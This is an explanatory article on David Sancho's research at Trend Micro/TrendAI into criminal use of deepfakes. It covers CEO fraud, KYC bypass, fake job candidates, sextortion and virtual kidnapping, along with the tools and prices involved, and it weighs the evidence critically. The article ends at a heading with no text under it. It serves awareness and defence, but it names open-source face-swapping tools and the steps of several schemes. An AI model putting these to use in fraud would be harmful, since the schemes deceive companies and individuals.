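# David Sancho on deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud

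## Who is David Sancho, and how does he study deepfake fraud?

David Sancho is a senior threat researcher at Trend Micro, a Tokyo-listed security company that now publishes its research under the name TrendAI. He studies how criminals make money online. Since 2023, he and a few colleagues have tracked how these criminals adopt generative AI, which produces text, sound and images. Deepfakes have become a large part of that work. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI to make a real person seem to say or do something they did not, or to make an invented person seem real. Criminals use deepfakes to steal money, open accounts under false names and blackmail people.

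### Terms

Voice cloning generates new speech in a particular person's voice. The user supplies a recorded sample, which may last only a few seconds, and types the words for the software to speak. Most voice cloning services work in several languages and some let the user adjust intonation and emotion, according to TrendAI's *Deepfake It 'til You Make It* (2025), the only report by Sancho and co-authors that deals solely with deepfakes.

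Face swapping replaces one face with another in an image or video. Some tools do this live. They take the webcam video, put the new face over the user's, and send the result to the video call.

CEO fraud is a form of business email compromise (BEC) in which someone posing as a senior executive gets an employee to send money or data. A plausible email can be enough, but a deepfake, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face, makes the request easier to believe.

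To hinder money laundering, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must check a customer's identity before opening an account, a process called know-your-customer (KYC). Online, a new customer usually supplies an identity document and shows their face to a camera, and the system compares the two. The process may include a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. A criminal who gets a deepfake past these checks can open an account under another name.

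### Career and co-authors

Sancho joined Trend Micro in 2002 after several technical security jobs, according to RSA Conference's *David Sancho*, an undated speaker biography that credits him with more than 27 years in the field. He spent most of that time working on malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *David Sancho* mentions ransomware campaigns and large botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and Cyber Magazine's *David Sancho* (2025) calls him a malware case investigator with contacts in law enforcement agencies in Southern Europe.

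His publications focus more on economics than those biographies suggest. *David Sancho*, TrendAI's index of his work, lists 22 articles going back to December 2018, and many of them treat crime as a trade. He has written on the underground software business, on cash machine malware as a commodity, on the Spanish-speaking criminal underground, and on how three criminal groups of different sizes compare with legitimate firms of the same size. In these reports, the "criminal underground" means the forums, marketplaces and messaging groups where criminals trade tools, services and advice. An August 2026 report describes the market for corrupt employees, including its recruiters and referral bonuses. When Sancho turned to deepfakes, he asked much the same questions about who sells them, for how much, and what buyers want them for.

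He works in the company's Forward-Looking Threat Research Team, which tries to look one to three years ahead and studies how a technology develops, how it affects society and how criminals could use it. His usual co-author on AI is Vincenzo Ciancaglini. Salvatore Gariuolo joined them for three reports in 2025 and 2026. Almost everything Sancho has published on deepfakes is joint work, and the reports don't separate his contribution from his co-authors'.

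### From the 2020 report to the November 2026 principles

The team's interest in the subject predates ChatGPT. In November 2020, Trend Micro published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with Europol, the EU's police agency, and UNICRI, the United Nations institute for crime and justice research (UNICRI, 2020). Sancho is one of its seven named authors, with Ciancaglini and Craig Gibson from Trend Micro and two people from each of the other bodies. The report separated documented misuse of AI from speculation and closed with a case study on deepfakes, citing their "considerable potential for a range of malicious and criminal purposes". Williams (2020) wrote in *Cybercriminals are leveraging AI for malicious use* that deepfakes were then the best-known use of AI as a means of attack, and the report called for new screening technology against disinformation and extortion.

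The slides for a November 2021 talk, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sancho, Eira and Klayn, 2021), cover morphed faces in fraudulent identity documents and two thefts involving an AI-made voice, one of $243,000 and one of $35 million.

The reports that matter most here came after generative AI reached the public:

- 15 August 2023: Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, asked whether generative AI was disrupting the criminal underground as it was disrupting industry. They answered with a one-word paragraph: "No."
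- 8 May 2024: TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, by the same pair, asked what had changed since. Criminals still lagged behind industry, but real criminal deepfake services had begun to appear.
- 30 July 2024: Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Surging Hype*, asked what had happened in the few weeks since the last update, and found criminal AI and deepfake offers multiplying.
- 24 October 2024: in *Generative AI in Elections* they asked what ordinary fraudsters, as distinct from hostile states, could gain from an election.
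- 9 July 2025: in *Deepfake It ‘til You Make It*, Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini of TrendAI asked how deepfakes fit into criminal business and which tools criminals use to make them.
- 28 January 2026, the date in Trend Micro's *Cybercriminal Underground* index: Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, reviewed 2025 and asked how effectively criminals were already using AI at scale.
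- 23 and 24 February 2026: in two studies, Sancho and Numaan Huq asked how quickly AI can turn a LinkedIn profile, or a holiday photo, into a tailored attack. Their titles give the answer as 30 minutes.
- 18 November 2026: in *Seven Principles Behind the Adoption of AI in Cybercrime*, Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini asked where AI is making old crimes faster and cheaper, and where its use is still bounded.

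Maras (2026) cites the 2023 report in *AI crime*, an article on UNICRI's website, when describing AI as a tool for hacking and malware. This shows that the report is used outside the company, but being cited is not a test of its findings.

### How the research works

The July 2025 report shows the method most clearly. Sancho and his co-authors first read what criminals write to each other, following underground forums and collecting advertisements, tutorials and "playbooks", which are step-by-step instructions for a particular crime. They describe three finds in some detail: a free guide to making video deepfakes, posted in November 2024; a package of manuals and software for defeating KYC checks, offered in early December; and a seller who, in January 2025, was making deepfake images to order for the same purpose. Sancho also searches the messaging service Telegram. For their review of 2025,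 he and Ciancaglini found several channels there exploiting the name of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot launched in 2023.

The 2025 report also surveys 25 ordinary commercial and open-source tools, ten for voice, ten for video and five for sexual images, and lists what each one does and costs. It includes them because criminals were recommending software in forum posts that anyone can download or subscribe to.

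Other evidence comes from cases reported by the press and the police. The press reported the best-known loss, $25 million from a company in Hong Kong, and the police reported the arrests of 27 people in Hong Kong in October 2024 and six in Spain in 2025. The last source is Trend Micro's own data, which the report uses only once.

All this is good evidence of what is for sale and what criminals are talking about. A tutorial on a forum shows that somebody thought the technique was worth teaching. Prices are stronger evidence, since any reader could have checked them at the time. The team also returns to the same kinds of places every year, so it can notice when things disappear. Some of the purpose-built criminal deepfake tools it found in 2024 had fallen out of use by 2025.

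The evidence is much weaker on whether the attacks work. The January 2025 seller said he had got past the KYC checks of two cryptocurrency exchanges, but neither exchange confirms this, and he had an incentive to say his service works. Sancho and his co-authors present it as the seller's claim, and they write that the December package "allegedly" contained what its seller listed. The report gives the features and prices of the 25 commercial tools, but no results from testing them against a real identity check.

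The team's work on criminal chatbots shows that a product can be very different from its advertisement. The seller of Xanthorox, which cost $300 a month, claimed to run an uncensored model on his own machines. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo examined the service for a November 2025 report and found strong evidence that it used one or more mainstream models, from providers such as Google, through a disguised connection. There is no published test like this for the deepfake services. Nor is there anything like the search the team ran for the 2020 report, which did not rely on sellers' claims. The team wrote detection rules for popular machine-learning software and ran them across VirusTotal, a large shared collection of suspicious files, to see whether malware writers were using that software.

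Reading forums also misses criminals who don't need them. In its 2025 report, TrendAI judges that most criminal effort goes into attacking companies and that beating KYC checks seems to be the biggest use of deepfakes. Both judgements may well be right, but they are based on what the team saw while monitoring the underground. A gang running romance scams with a $10 subscription has little reason to advertise it, and a group with a reliable way into a bank would want to keep it secret. Forum monitoring can't measure total losses for the same reason. The arrests prove that real gangs used deepfakes, but they don't show how many victims would have paid without them.

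The 2025 report also does not specify which forums it covers, how many posts the team read, or how the team chose its examples. Academic work on similar material can be more open about this. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), for example, describe their small sample as more than 160 forum conversations from a seven-month period, taken from a commercial threat-intelligence platform. The single figure from Trend Micro's internal data is even harder to assess. It shows deepfakes rising from 4% of attempted scam video scenarios in February 2025 to 24% in March. Without the number of cases or an account of how the company collected them, the sixfold jump could reflect a change in crime, a change in what the company's products detected, or a handful of incidents.

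### The employer's interest, and whose words they are

Trend Micro sells deepfake detection. Near its end, the 2025 report says that people must adopt tools for detecting deepfakes, then describes the company's own, though it admits that they are not foolproof. This kind of conflict of interest is a common complaint about the whole industry. *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, opens with the AI-powered crime revolution that "cyber security marketers" keep announcing. It argues that AI is not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime.

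It would be unfair to call Sancho simply a marketer. His 2023 answer was "No", and according to the summary of the November 2026 report, AI "has yet to create new cybercrime", which is close to what Lyne and MacColl think. Neither is much of a sales pitch. The commercial interest probably affects the emphasis more than the findings. The January 2026 review describes the "explosive democratization" of deepfakes and says that criminals are successfully impersonating bank customers on video calls, but gives no count of attempts or successes. The prices, the tutorials and the police cases deserve more weight than such adjectives.

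Quotations attributed to Sancho may also not be his own words. In the press release for Trend Micro's *AI-Generated Media Drives Real-World Fraud, Identity Theft, and Business Compromise* (2025), he says that "AI-generated media is not just a future risk, it's a real business threat" and calls the research a wake-up call. Five days later in Australia, Bushell-Embling's *Cyber attackers using sophisticated deepfake tools* (2025) attributed an almost identical statement to Andrew Philp, Trend Micro's field chief information security officer for Australia and New Zealand. Two people did not write the same four sentences independently, so whoever drafted them, they are the company's message and very weak evidence of what Sancho himself thinks.

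Something similar happened in early 2026, when SecurityBrief Asia quoted him as saying "The 2026 outlook is not apocalyptic but it's incremental". The line is nearly word for word from the review he wrote with Ciancaglini. This case is milder because he was a named author of the original, but the quote still attributes a joint sentence to him alone.

Techzine's interview on deepfakes, *Identity has become malleable for cyber attackers*, apparently from early 2026, is better evidence of Sancho's own views. Much of it is the journalist's paraphrase, and it too mentions Trend Micro's products, but some of his own reasoning comes through. He ranks voice well ahead of video as a threat. Phone fraud with AI voices is "extremely mature" and costs criminals almost nothing to set up, he says, while video is less advanced but still dangerous. He also talks about shame, which the joint reports on companies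 hardly mention. He argues that employees who fall for these deceptions are still stigmatised because organisations have not yet grasped how convincing they are.

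## How are deepfakes used against companies and individuals?

In the July 2025 TrendAI report, Sancho and co-authors sort deepfake schemes by whether the victim is a company or an individual, and by whether the scheme is broad or targeted. In a broad scheme, the criminal uses much the same material on many victims and needs to know little about any of them. In a targeted scheme, the criminal prepares for one chosen victim.

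| | Broad | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | KYC bypass | CEO fraud, fake job candidates |
| Individuals | Celebrity advertisements, romance scams, sextortion | Virtual kidnapping, stranded-traveller scam |

The boundaries are loose. Romance scams and sextortion can also be targeted, as the report notes.

The report's assessment that most criminal effort goes into attacking companies depends partly on whether KYC bypass counts as an attack on a company. The criminal deceives a bank, but usually to get an account rather than to take the bank's money, and the money that later passes through the account may well come from victims of romance or investment scams. Both gangs whose arrests the report mentions defrauded individuals, the one in Hong Kong through romance scams and the one in Spain through an investment scam.

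### CEO fraud

CEO fraud starts with research to find an employee who can move money and an executive whom that employee will obey. The criminal then invents a reason for the payment and uses a deepfake when a careful employee might start to doubt the story. If the deception works, the employee sends the company's money to the criminal.

The best-known case happened in Hong Kong in January 2024. Someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office of Arup, a British engineering company, emailed a finance employee to discuss confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious but put his doubts aside. He joined a group video call on which everyone else looked and sounded like a colleague but was fake. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud when he checked with head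 office. Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, and said they had not compromised its internal systems.

Sancho and co-authors write that "the whole real-time video conversation was false", but "real-time" is almost certainly a mistake. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police told reporters that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to HKFP (2024), a Hong Kong news site. The Hong Kong Government repeated this four months later in *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator. The fraudster gave the instructions, ended the meeting under some pretext, and sent further instructions by instant message. This fits the victim's recollection, reported in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, that the "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it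 in a hurry.

The mistake matters because criminals can't use a recording to answer questions. They needed a meeting in which an employee would listen to his superiors without interrupting, not software that could maintain a false face during a live conversation. The case shows that criminals can use fake video to commit a very large theft, but it doesn't show that they could impersonate an executive live in early 2024.

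Someone tried much the same thing in Hong Kong that May. A staff member at a multinational trading company got a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer in the UK and spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with him. The employee was told to send nearly HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe the fraudster again played altered public footage.

Sancho and co-authors also wrongly describe the report's other example of CEO fraud, a 2019 attack on a British company, as using "a deepfake WhatsApp audio message". The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) describes three phone calls. In the first, the head of a British energy firm thought he was speaking to his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company, who asked him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within an hour. He paid,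 and the fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money. When they called a third time to ask for another payment, he refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. Trend Micro's own earlier account, *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company*, also describes calls.

The evidence that the callers used AI is fairly thin. It comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, whose fraud expert believed the callers had used commercial voice software. He tried one such product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. Investigators had not identified any suspects. If the callers did use AI, this attack may have been more interactive than the Hong Kong one five years later.

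### KYC bypass

KYC bypass takes much less preparation, because the criminal doesn't care which bank opens the account. The criminal starts with a stolen or forged identity document, obtains a fake image or video of a matching face, and applies as a new customer.

A fake that gets past one company's check may also get past another's, because it doesn't refer to a particular bank and most banks and exchanges ask for roughly the same thing. Reusing it spreads the cost of making it over several accounts. A rejection does the criminal little harm, since they can apply somewhere else.

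The accounts are valuable because they let fraudsters receive stolen money without using their own names. Police who follow a transfer may find only the person whose identity document was stolen. TrendAI thinks this is probably why KYC bypass is so popular, since it gives criminals anonymous accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges, which they can use to launder money. Most of the other schemes in the table need accounts like these.

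Some criminals also use deepfakes to borrow money in other people's names. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of stealing identities and using a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The Hong Kong Government said this was the first AI face-swapping case the police had solved. The loans involved HK$200,000 over about ten months, a thousandth of what Arup lost in a week.

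In a more recent case, Spain's national police arrested a man in Murcia in August 2026, as reported in Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA que utilizaba* (2026). He had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He targeted a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to prove who they are online and to sign documents with legal effect. Like a bank doing a KYC check, the company had to decide over live video whether a face belonged to the person on the document. The suspect's face-changing software failed for a moment, exposing his real face on camera.

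The figure of 38 refers to attempts, not successes, and the case suggests that this kind of fraud takes effort. The suspect allegedly had forged documents and more than 320 phone lines spread over 24 devices. In the press statement quoted in BetaNews' *AI-generated deepfakes used to drive attacks*, Sancho says that criminals are bypassing financial safeguards "with alarming ease", which may be true of some criminals but wasn't true of this man.

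### Fake job candidates

Some criminals use deepfakes to apply for remote jobs as somebody else. They use a real person's likeness and an excellent CV, usually taken from a site such as LinkedIn. During the video interview, live face swapping makes the applicant look like that person, while a chatbot supplies answers to the technical questions.

The criminal then has a company laptop, access to the network and a salary. According to TrendAI, fake employees avoid attention for a few months before they steal internal data or deploy ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays. The wait makes this the slowest of the schemes against companies, but the deepfake may only have to work during a job interview.

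Ciancaglini and Sancho give North Korea as their main example of the employment scam in the January 2026 review. Its state-sponsored workers invent employment histories, use stolen credentials and improve their profile photos with AI. Some have kept their jobs for months or years. They steal data and intellectual property, and also earn salaries for the North Korean state. The review doesn't mention live face swapping by these workers, so the example is better evidence for the employment scam in general than for deepfake interviews.

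### Celebrity advertisements and romance scams

Criminals use deepfakes to make fake advertisements in which a celebrity or other trusted person recommends an investment, often a cryptocurrency. The victim buys a currency that is worthless or doesn't exist, and the criminal disappears with the money. Criminals have used the likenesses of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Changpeng Zhao, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One video can reach many people, few of whom know the celebrity well enough to notice small errors. In May 2024 TrendAI described deepfakes as increasingly cheap and good enough for this audience.

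Politicians are useful to fraudsters for similar reasons. During an election, a lot of footage of candidates is online, and their supporters expect requests for money. Sancho and Ciancaglini's October 2024 report on elections covers this kind of fraud.

It is hard to tell how many people lose money to such videos. The Hong Kong police identified 21 deepfake clips of officials or celebrities between November 2023 and May 2024, 20 of them by the end of January. The Hong Kong Government said that, as of June, the police had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. Some victims may not have reported their losses or connected them with a particular video. The Spanish arrests show that a gang thought such advertisements worth paying for, and that police there found a fraud behind them.

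In a romance scam, the criminal spends weeks or months gaining the victim's trust, usually by posing as an attractive stranger or an expert in cryptocurrency investment, and then takes their money. Criminals call it "pig butchering" when they fatten up the victim with attention first. Scammers using stolen photos once had to make excuses when a suspicious victim asked for a video call. With face swapping, they can accept the call or send a video. The deepfake makes the story more believable, but most of the persuasion still happens in ordinary conversation.

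### Virtual kidnapping and the stranded traveller

In a virtual kidnapping, the criminal calls someone and claims to be holding a relative, often a son or daughter. The victim hears what sounds like that relative in distress, but the criminal has cloned the voice from a recording, usually found on social media. The supposed hostage is safe and knows nothing about the call. The scheme works only if the family pays before anyone reaches the relative.

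In the older stranded-traveller scam, a criminal takes over someone's email account and writes to everyone in the address book, saying that the owner has had an accident or is stuck abroad and urgently needs money. A cloned voice makes the story harder to dismiss. Ciancaglini and Sancho treat virtual kidnapping as an enhanced version of this scam with a much greater psychological effect. They argue that it can reach well beyond the elderly people such scams traditionally caught, and is particularly effective even against people who are careful about security. That is plausible, since a parent who hears a child screaming is not thinking about security, but the review gives no success rate.

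### Sextortion with fabricated images

Criminals can now commit sextortion using an ordinary photo from social media. They use software to produce a fake nude from it or put the victim's face on someone else's body, then threaten to publish the result unless the victim pays. Previously, they had to persuade the victim to send a real intimate image, or steal one.

Sextortion can work even with a deepfake, because the victim has no easy way to prove to classmates, colleagues or family that the image is fake. Ciancaglini and Sancho expect deepfakes to expose people whom sextortion previously threatened less, particularly teenagers active on social media and elderly people who may not know the technology exists. Victims also have trouble getting the images removed.

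Sancho and co-authors add that the law in many places has not caught up. Hong Kong is an exception, because its 2021 offence of publishing or threatening to publish intimate images without consent also covers images altered with AI.

When the images show children, they also hinder investigators, who have to separate fabricated images from pictures of real abuse and may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist while a real one needs help.

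### Does voice work better than video?

In May 2024, TrendAI argued that criminals preferred audio for targeted attacks on individuals because deepfake videos could not yet fool people who knew the subject well. A cloned voice was more convincing, cost less and needed less source material. A mother may notice that her son's face moves strangely in a video, but on a bad phone line she can judge only by his voice.

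The Hong Kong case, which had been public for three months by then, leaves the argument about close relatives more or less intact, even though Arup's employee sent $25.6 million after seeing several people he took for colleagues on video. An employee in Hong Kong need not know a finance chief in London well, and he never had a conversation with him. The faces may not have been very artificial either. Chan believed that the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices, according to RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. The case shows that video could fool a distant subordinate who was only listening.

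The 2019 case supports it more directly. The British executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, so if the voice was fake, it convinced someone who knew the real one.

Jessica Barker of the security company Cygenta told Page (2026), in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*, that attackers use voice cloning more often than video, which they typically keep for specific, high-value targets. Sancho also ranks voice well ahead of video. Among companies, though, the gap between the two in reported incidents is small.

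### How common are the attacks, and what do they cost?

Deepfakes' share of attempted scam video scenarios jumped from 4% to 24% in March 2025, according to an internal Trend Micro figure in the 2025 report's passage on romance scams. The report doesn't define a "scenario" or specify the denominator, which could be every suspicious video the company's products examined or only videos from long conversational scams.

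The rise from 4% to 24% is not good evidence of a sixfold increase in deepfake fraud, because the percentages don't show how many deepfakes there were. With 25 videos a month, the rise would mean going from one deepfake to six. With 25,000, it would mean going from 1,000 to 6,000. The percentage could also rise without any additional deepfakes, since four out of 100 videos is 4% and four out of 17 is about 24%. The report came out in July but gives no figure for April, May or June, so a reader can't tell whether March was the start of a trend or an odd month.

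Gartner, a research and advisory company, conducted an independent survey of 297 chief information security officers and their equivalents between March and May 2026. In the previous 12 months, 41% had at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call and 36% had one on a video call, according to Gibson (2026), in *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise*. Email attacks were more common, with 79% reporting phishing or business email compromise.

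Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) reports a survey of 302 security leaders, in which 43% reported deepfake audio calls and 37% reported deepfake video calls. Neither figure had risen since the earlier survey. With samples of about 300, each figure has a margin of error of five or six percentage points even if the sampling was perfectly random, so the surveys show no clear change. Gartner (2025) also found that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack, but that figure includes attacks on automated processes and isn't comparable with the figures for calls.

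These surveys count organisations with at least one incident, so a company with one fake call counts the same as a company with 100. They also count attempts that employees detect alongside those that succeed, as Hinton (2026) points out in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call*. They leave out deepfakes that nobody notices.

Other surveys from September 2026 produced very different figures, depending on who was asked and what they were asked. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) covers a US survey with a much lower figure than Gartner's. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) covers one with a much higher figure, in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. Because this figure counts suspected incidents, it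 may include some that did not involve deepfakes. A quarter of the victims in that survey had lost more than $1 million, which suggests that successful attacks can be very expensive, but does not show how much of the loss was due to the deepfake.

Police figures can be far smaller. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator cited a study reporting a tenfold annual increase in deepfake scams there. The government replied that the police had recorded three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting them separately in 2023. The police had surely missed some, and the 27 romance-scam arrests came four months later. The three cases involved about HK$204 million in total, and the Arup case accounted for 98% of it.

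## What tools do criminals use, and how fast are they adopting them?

In early 2024, most of the deepfakes that Sancho and his co-authors found for sale were custom work by individual sellers. Within about a year, criminals were discussing software that anyone can subscribe to or download.

### From custom fakes to ordinary software

The deepfake sellers that TrendAI described in May 2024 posted samples, usually of celebrities, in Telegram groups next to a price list. Prices usually ran from $10 for an image to $500 for a minute of video, though some sellers charged more. Others specialised in bypassing KYC checks and made images to match stolen identity documents that customers supplied. Some guaranteed success at particular cryptocurrency exchanges, though a guarantee from an anonymous criminal may be worth little.

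By the end of July, Sancho and Ciancaglini had found packaged applications that let criminals make their own fakes.

| Application | What the seller claimed it could do |
|---|---|
| DeepNude Pro | Turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude |
| Deepfake 3D Pro | Make a talking 3D avatar from a photo, with recorded or generated speech |
| Deepfake AI | Put a new face into a recorded video |
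| SwapFace | Swap faces live, as a filter on a video stream |
| Avatar AI VideoCallSpoofer | Make a 3D avatar from one picture that copies an actor's movements live |

Sancho and Ciancaglini thought Deepfake 3D Pro could help criminals bypass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, or produce a video in which a celebrity addresses each victim by name. They thought the two live tools could enable video-conference scams like the one in Hong Kong, although the fraudsters there had used recordings.

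A year later, some of the criminal tools from 2024 had fallen out of use. TrendAI doesn't name them, so it isn't clear whether they include any of these five. Criminals were now discussing general-purpose software, and many products were available. Voice cloning from ElevenLabs or Resemble AI started at $5 a month, although ElevenLabs' top plan cost $1,320. Among face-swapping services, FaceMagic started at about $10 a month and DeepSwap at about $20.

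However, the programs criminals named in the forum posts were mostly free. The November 2024 guide used Deep-Live-Cam, and the January 2025 seller used DeepFaceLive and DeepFaceLab. All three are open-source, so users can run them on their own computers without opening an account that might identify them. Criminals may care more about that anonymity than about saving $20 a month.

TrendAI suggests that general-purpose software became so widely available that it made the criminal versions obsolete. A company with thousands of paying customers can spend far more on improving a face swap than someone selling to a few criminals on Telegram. Cloud services also do the computing, so their users no longer need powerful hardware. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, found that a significant share of the AI tools made for cybercrime had little value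 or were outright scams. In July 2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini had already noticed that criminal image generators were catching on slowly, perhaps because criminals could use an ordinary one such as Stable Diffusion.

Ordinary face-swapping software produces a face, but criminals also need to know how to get that face into a banking app that uses a phone camera, and what a particular exchange will ask for, so sellers could still offer help. The package that TrendAI found in December 2024 allegedly provided this help through manuals, training videos, fake camera applications and a service that would get customers' own accounts through verification. It also included a private deepfake program, so purpose-built software had not disappeared.

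The January 2025 seller openly named his tools. His customers could have downloaded the same tools, but paid him to save themselves the trouble. In their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho described KYC bypass services that came with tutorials and customer support, and bots that made fake nudes for $5.

In May 2024, $500 bought a minute of finished video from someone with the skill to make it. The same amount would have paid for two years of DeepSwap in 2025, but that subscription buys only software, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. The later reports give no price for custom video, so they don't show whether skilled work also got cheaper.

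### Researching a target in 30 minutes

Besides making a convincing fake, a criminal running a targeted scheme has to find out what the victim cares about and whom they trust. In February 2026, Sancho and Numaan Huq, another threat researcher on his team, published two tests of how much AI could shorten this work. The tests produced material for phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages and websites to get money or information, and didn't involve deepfakes.

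The first, TrendAI's *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, looked at company leaders, from directors up to chief executives, with Trend Micro itself as the main example. The researchers' program used only public posts and pictures to profile each person, pick three subjects likely to interest them, draft emails on those subjects and guess their work address. For colleagues who worked on AI security, the researchers also had an AI coding assistant build a website for an invented security product in less than three minutes. One researcher built the program in just over 24 hours. Profiling a company's entire leadership team and producing the phishing pages then took less than half an hour.

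Huq and Sancho, in *From Holiday Snap to Custom Scam in 30 Minutes*, did something similar with about 30 of a person's public Instagram pictures. Their program produced a website called "Culinary Journey" for a popular Southeast Asian food vlogger. It inferred from another person's pictures that she had recovered from breast cancer, ranked this as the best topic for reaching her and wrote her an email about recovery. The AI model didn't refuse, since discussing someone's recovery from cancer isn't suspicious.

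The year before, two researchers had spent nearly a week making the same kind of profile by hand. One researcher built the new program in about three days, so it would have saved time on the first target.

A targeted scam is worth attempting only if the criminal can expect to make more than the preparation costs. Suppose that one attempt in 100 succeeds. If each attempt costs $2,000 in labor to prepare, a successful one must bring in at least $200,000 to break even. If preparation costs $10, $1,000 is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how cheap research could expose people to targeted scams who previously had too little money to justify the work.

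Huq and Sancho's test only partly supports their conclusion that criminals can now aim highly personalised scams at ordinary people. A popular vlogger is not typical of ordinary people, and the program could collect pictures only from public profiles. It also generated hundreds of possible email addresses for each target, because a private address is much harder to guess than a company one. Neither study reports whether anyone fell for the emails, or whether the half-hour profile was as accurate as the one that took a week. Criminals also still need someone to deal with the victim, receive the money and launder it.

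TrendAI writes that the LinkedIn project "does not demonstrate a novel technique" but "establishes a new baseline", which is a fair description.

### Why criminals adopt some tools and not others

In May 2024, TrendAI explained the slow adoption of AI with three rules about criminals who are in it for the money:

- They want an easy life, so they look for the least work and the lowest risk of prison.
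- They adopt a new tool only if it pays better than what already works, and not just because it is new.
- They prefer evolution to revolution, since every unfamiliar element in a crime is something else that could go wrong.

A criminal who runs the stranded-traveller scam already has a stolen email account, a list of contacts, a story and a way to receive money. He can add a cloned voice for perhaps $5, and if it doesn't convince anyone he can go back to email. Training his own AI model would take computing power, data and expertise that he probably doesn't have, and the result would almost certainly be worse than the commercial models that criminals already trick into helping them.

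*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a forum user who sells sexual content on social media behind an invented "model face" and seems to economise on tools. The user bought better equipment only as money came in. Most customers get a voice message made with live voice cloning. Those who want more proof get a fake photo with the model's name, and the user makes a deepfake video call only "in very specific cases".

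The three rules are sensible but loose, because they fit either outcome. If criminals ignore a tool, it doesn't pay well enough yet, and if they rush to adopt it, it does. The rules are better at predicting that cheap additions to existing scams will come before anything more ambitious than at predicting when either will happen. Hilt and McArdle, two of Sancho's colleagues, have applied what the company calls its "Three Laws of Cybercrime Adoption" to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and they also expect a predictable, evolutionary pattern.

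The rules also leave out saturation, which is what Hughes and colleagues call the effect of too many criminals using the same trick. On the forums they studied, people who make money from fake sexual relationships complained that customers had become wary of automated conversations. One user advised another, who was working with a real woman, to advertise that fact and charge more. Deepfakes may also become less profitable as more people come to expect them.

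### How have the forecasts held up?

In May 2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote for TrendAI that generative AI could enable truly disruptive attacks, but that these would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months, which meant between May 2025 and May 2026.

The forecast is hard to judge because it defines neither "disruptive" nor "widespread". By the spring of 2026, deepfake calls were common among the companies that Gartner surveyed, but no more common than in its previous survey, and calls that employees report and ignore cause little disruption. The forecast was fairly accurate if it meant that many companies would encounter deepfakes, but there is little evidence for the stronger reading, that deepfakes would transform fraud.

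Less than three months after that cautious forecast, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that the sophistication of deepfake tools had "already considerably improved". They based this on new applications, which they knew mainly from advertisements. New products show that sellers expected demand, but they don't show that the fakes had become more convincing.

By July 2025 TrendAI was presenting deepfakes as a current threat to business, and Security MEA put that message in its headline, *Deepfakes Moves Beyond Hype Into Real-World Exploitation*. The evidence was better this time, because police in Hong Kong and Spain had arrested gangs that used deepfakes. TrendAI also thought that deepfake scams were growing at an accelerating rate, but its only figure for growth was the one-month jump in scam video scenarios, which can't show acceleration.

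Ciancaglini and Sancho were calmer about 2026. They expected incremental change rather than an apocalypse, with deepfakes continuing to get better and cheaper. The same review also describes a decisive move from experimentation to industrialisation, which leaves a very different impression, though the two statements are compatible if "industrialisation" means doing familiar things on a larger scale. The review is less clear about video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which create scenes from a written description. It calls a new wave of attacks uncertain, then says that video deepfakes becoming a major threat is "simply a matter of when", without giving a date against which the forecast could be tested.

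The forecast of incremental change has been the most accurate so far, and Sancho and his co-authors still hold to it. In November 2026, TrendAI summarised their seven principles by saying that AI has not yet created new cybercrime but is "industrializing the old kind", making it faster, cheaper and easier to scale. According to the summary, the principles show where this is already happening and where AI "remains bounded".

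In July 2024, by contrast, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that deepfakes "do not just improve old tricks but enable new original scams". Whether this contradicts the later view depends on what counts as new. Sextortion with fabricated images is probably the best candidate for an original scam, because the victim doesn't have to have taken an intimate picture. It gives criminals a new method and a new group of victims, but blackmail is an old crime. Fraudsters were impersonating executives, lovers and stranded relatives long before they had deepfakes. The November 2026 view fits these cases better. It is also what one would have predicted from the third rule, which was published less than three months before the July 2024 claim.

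### What independent studies of forums found

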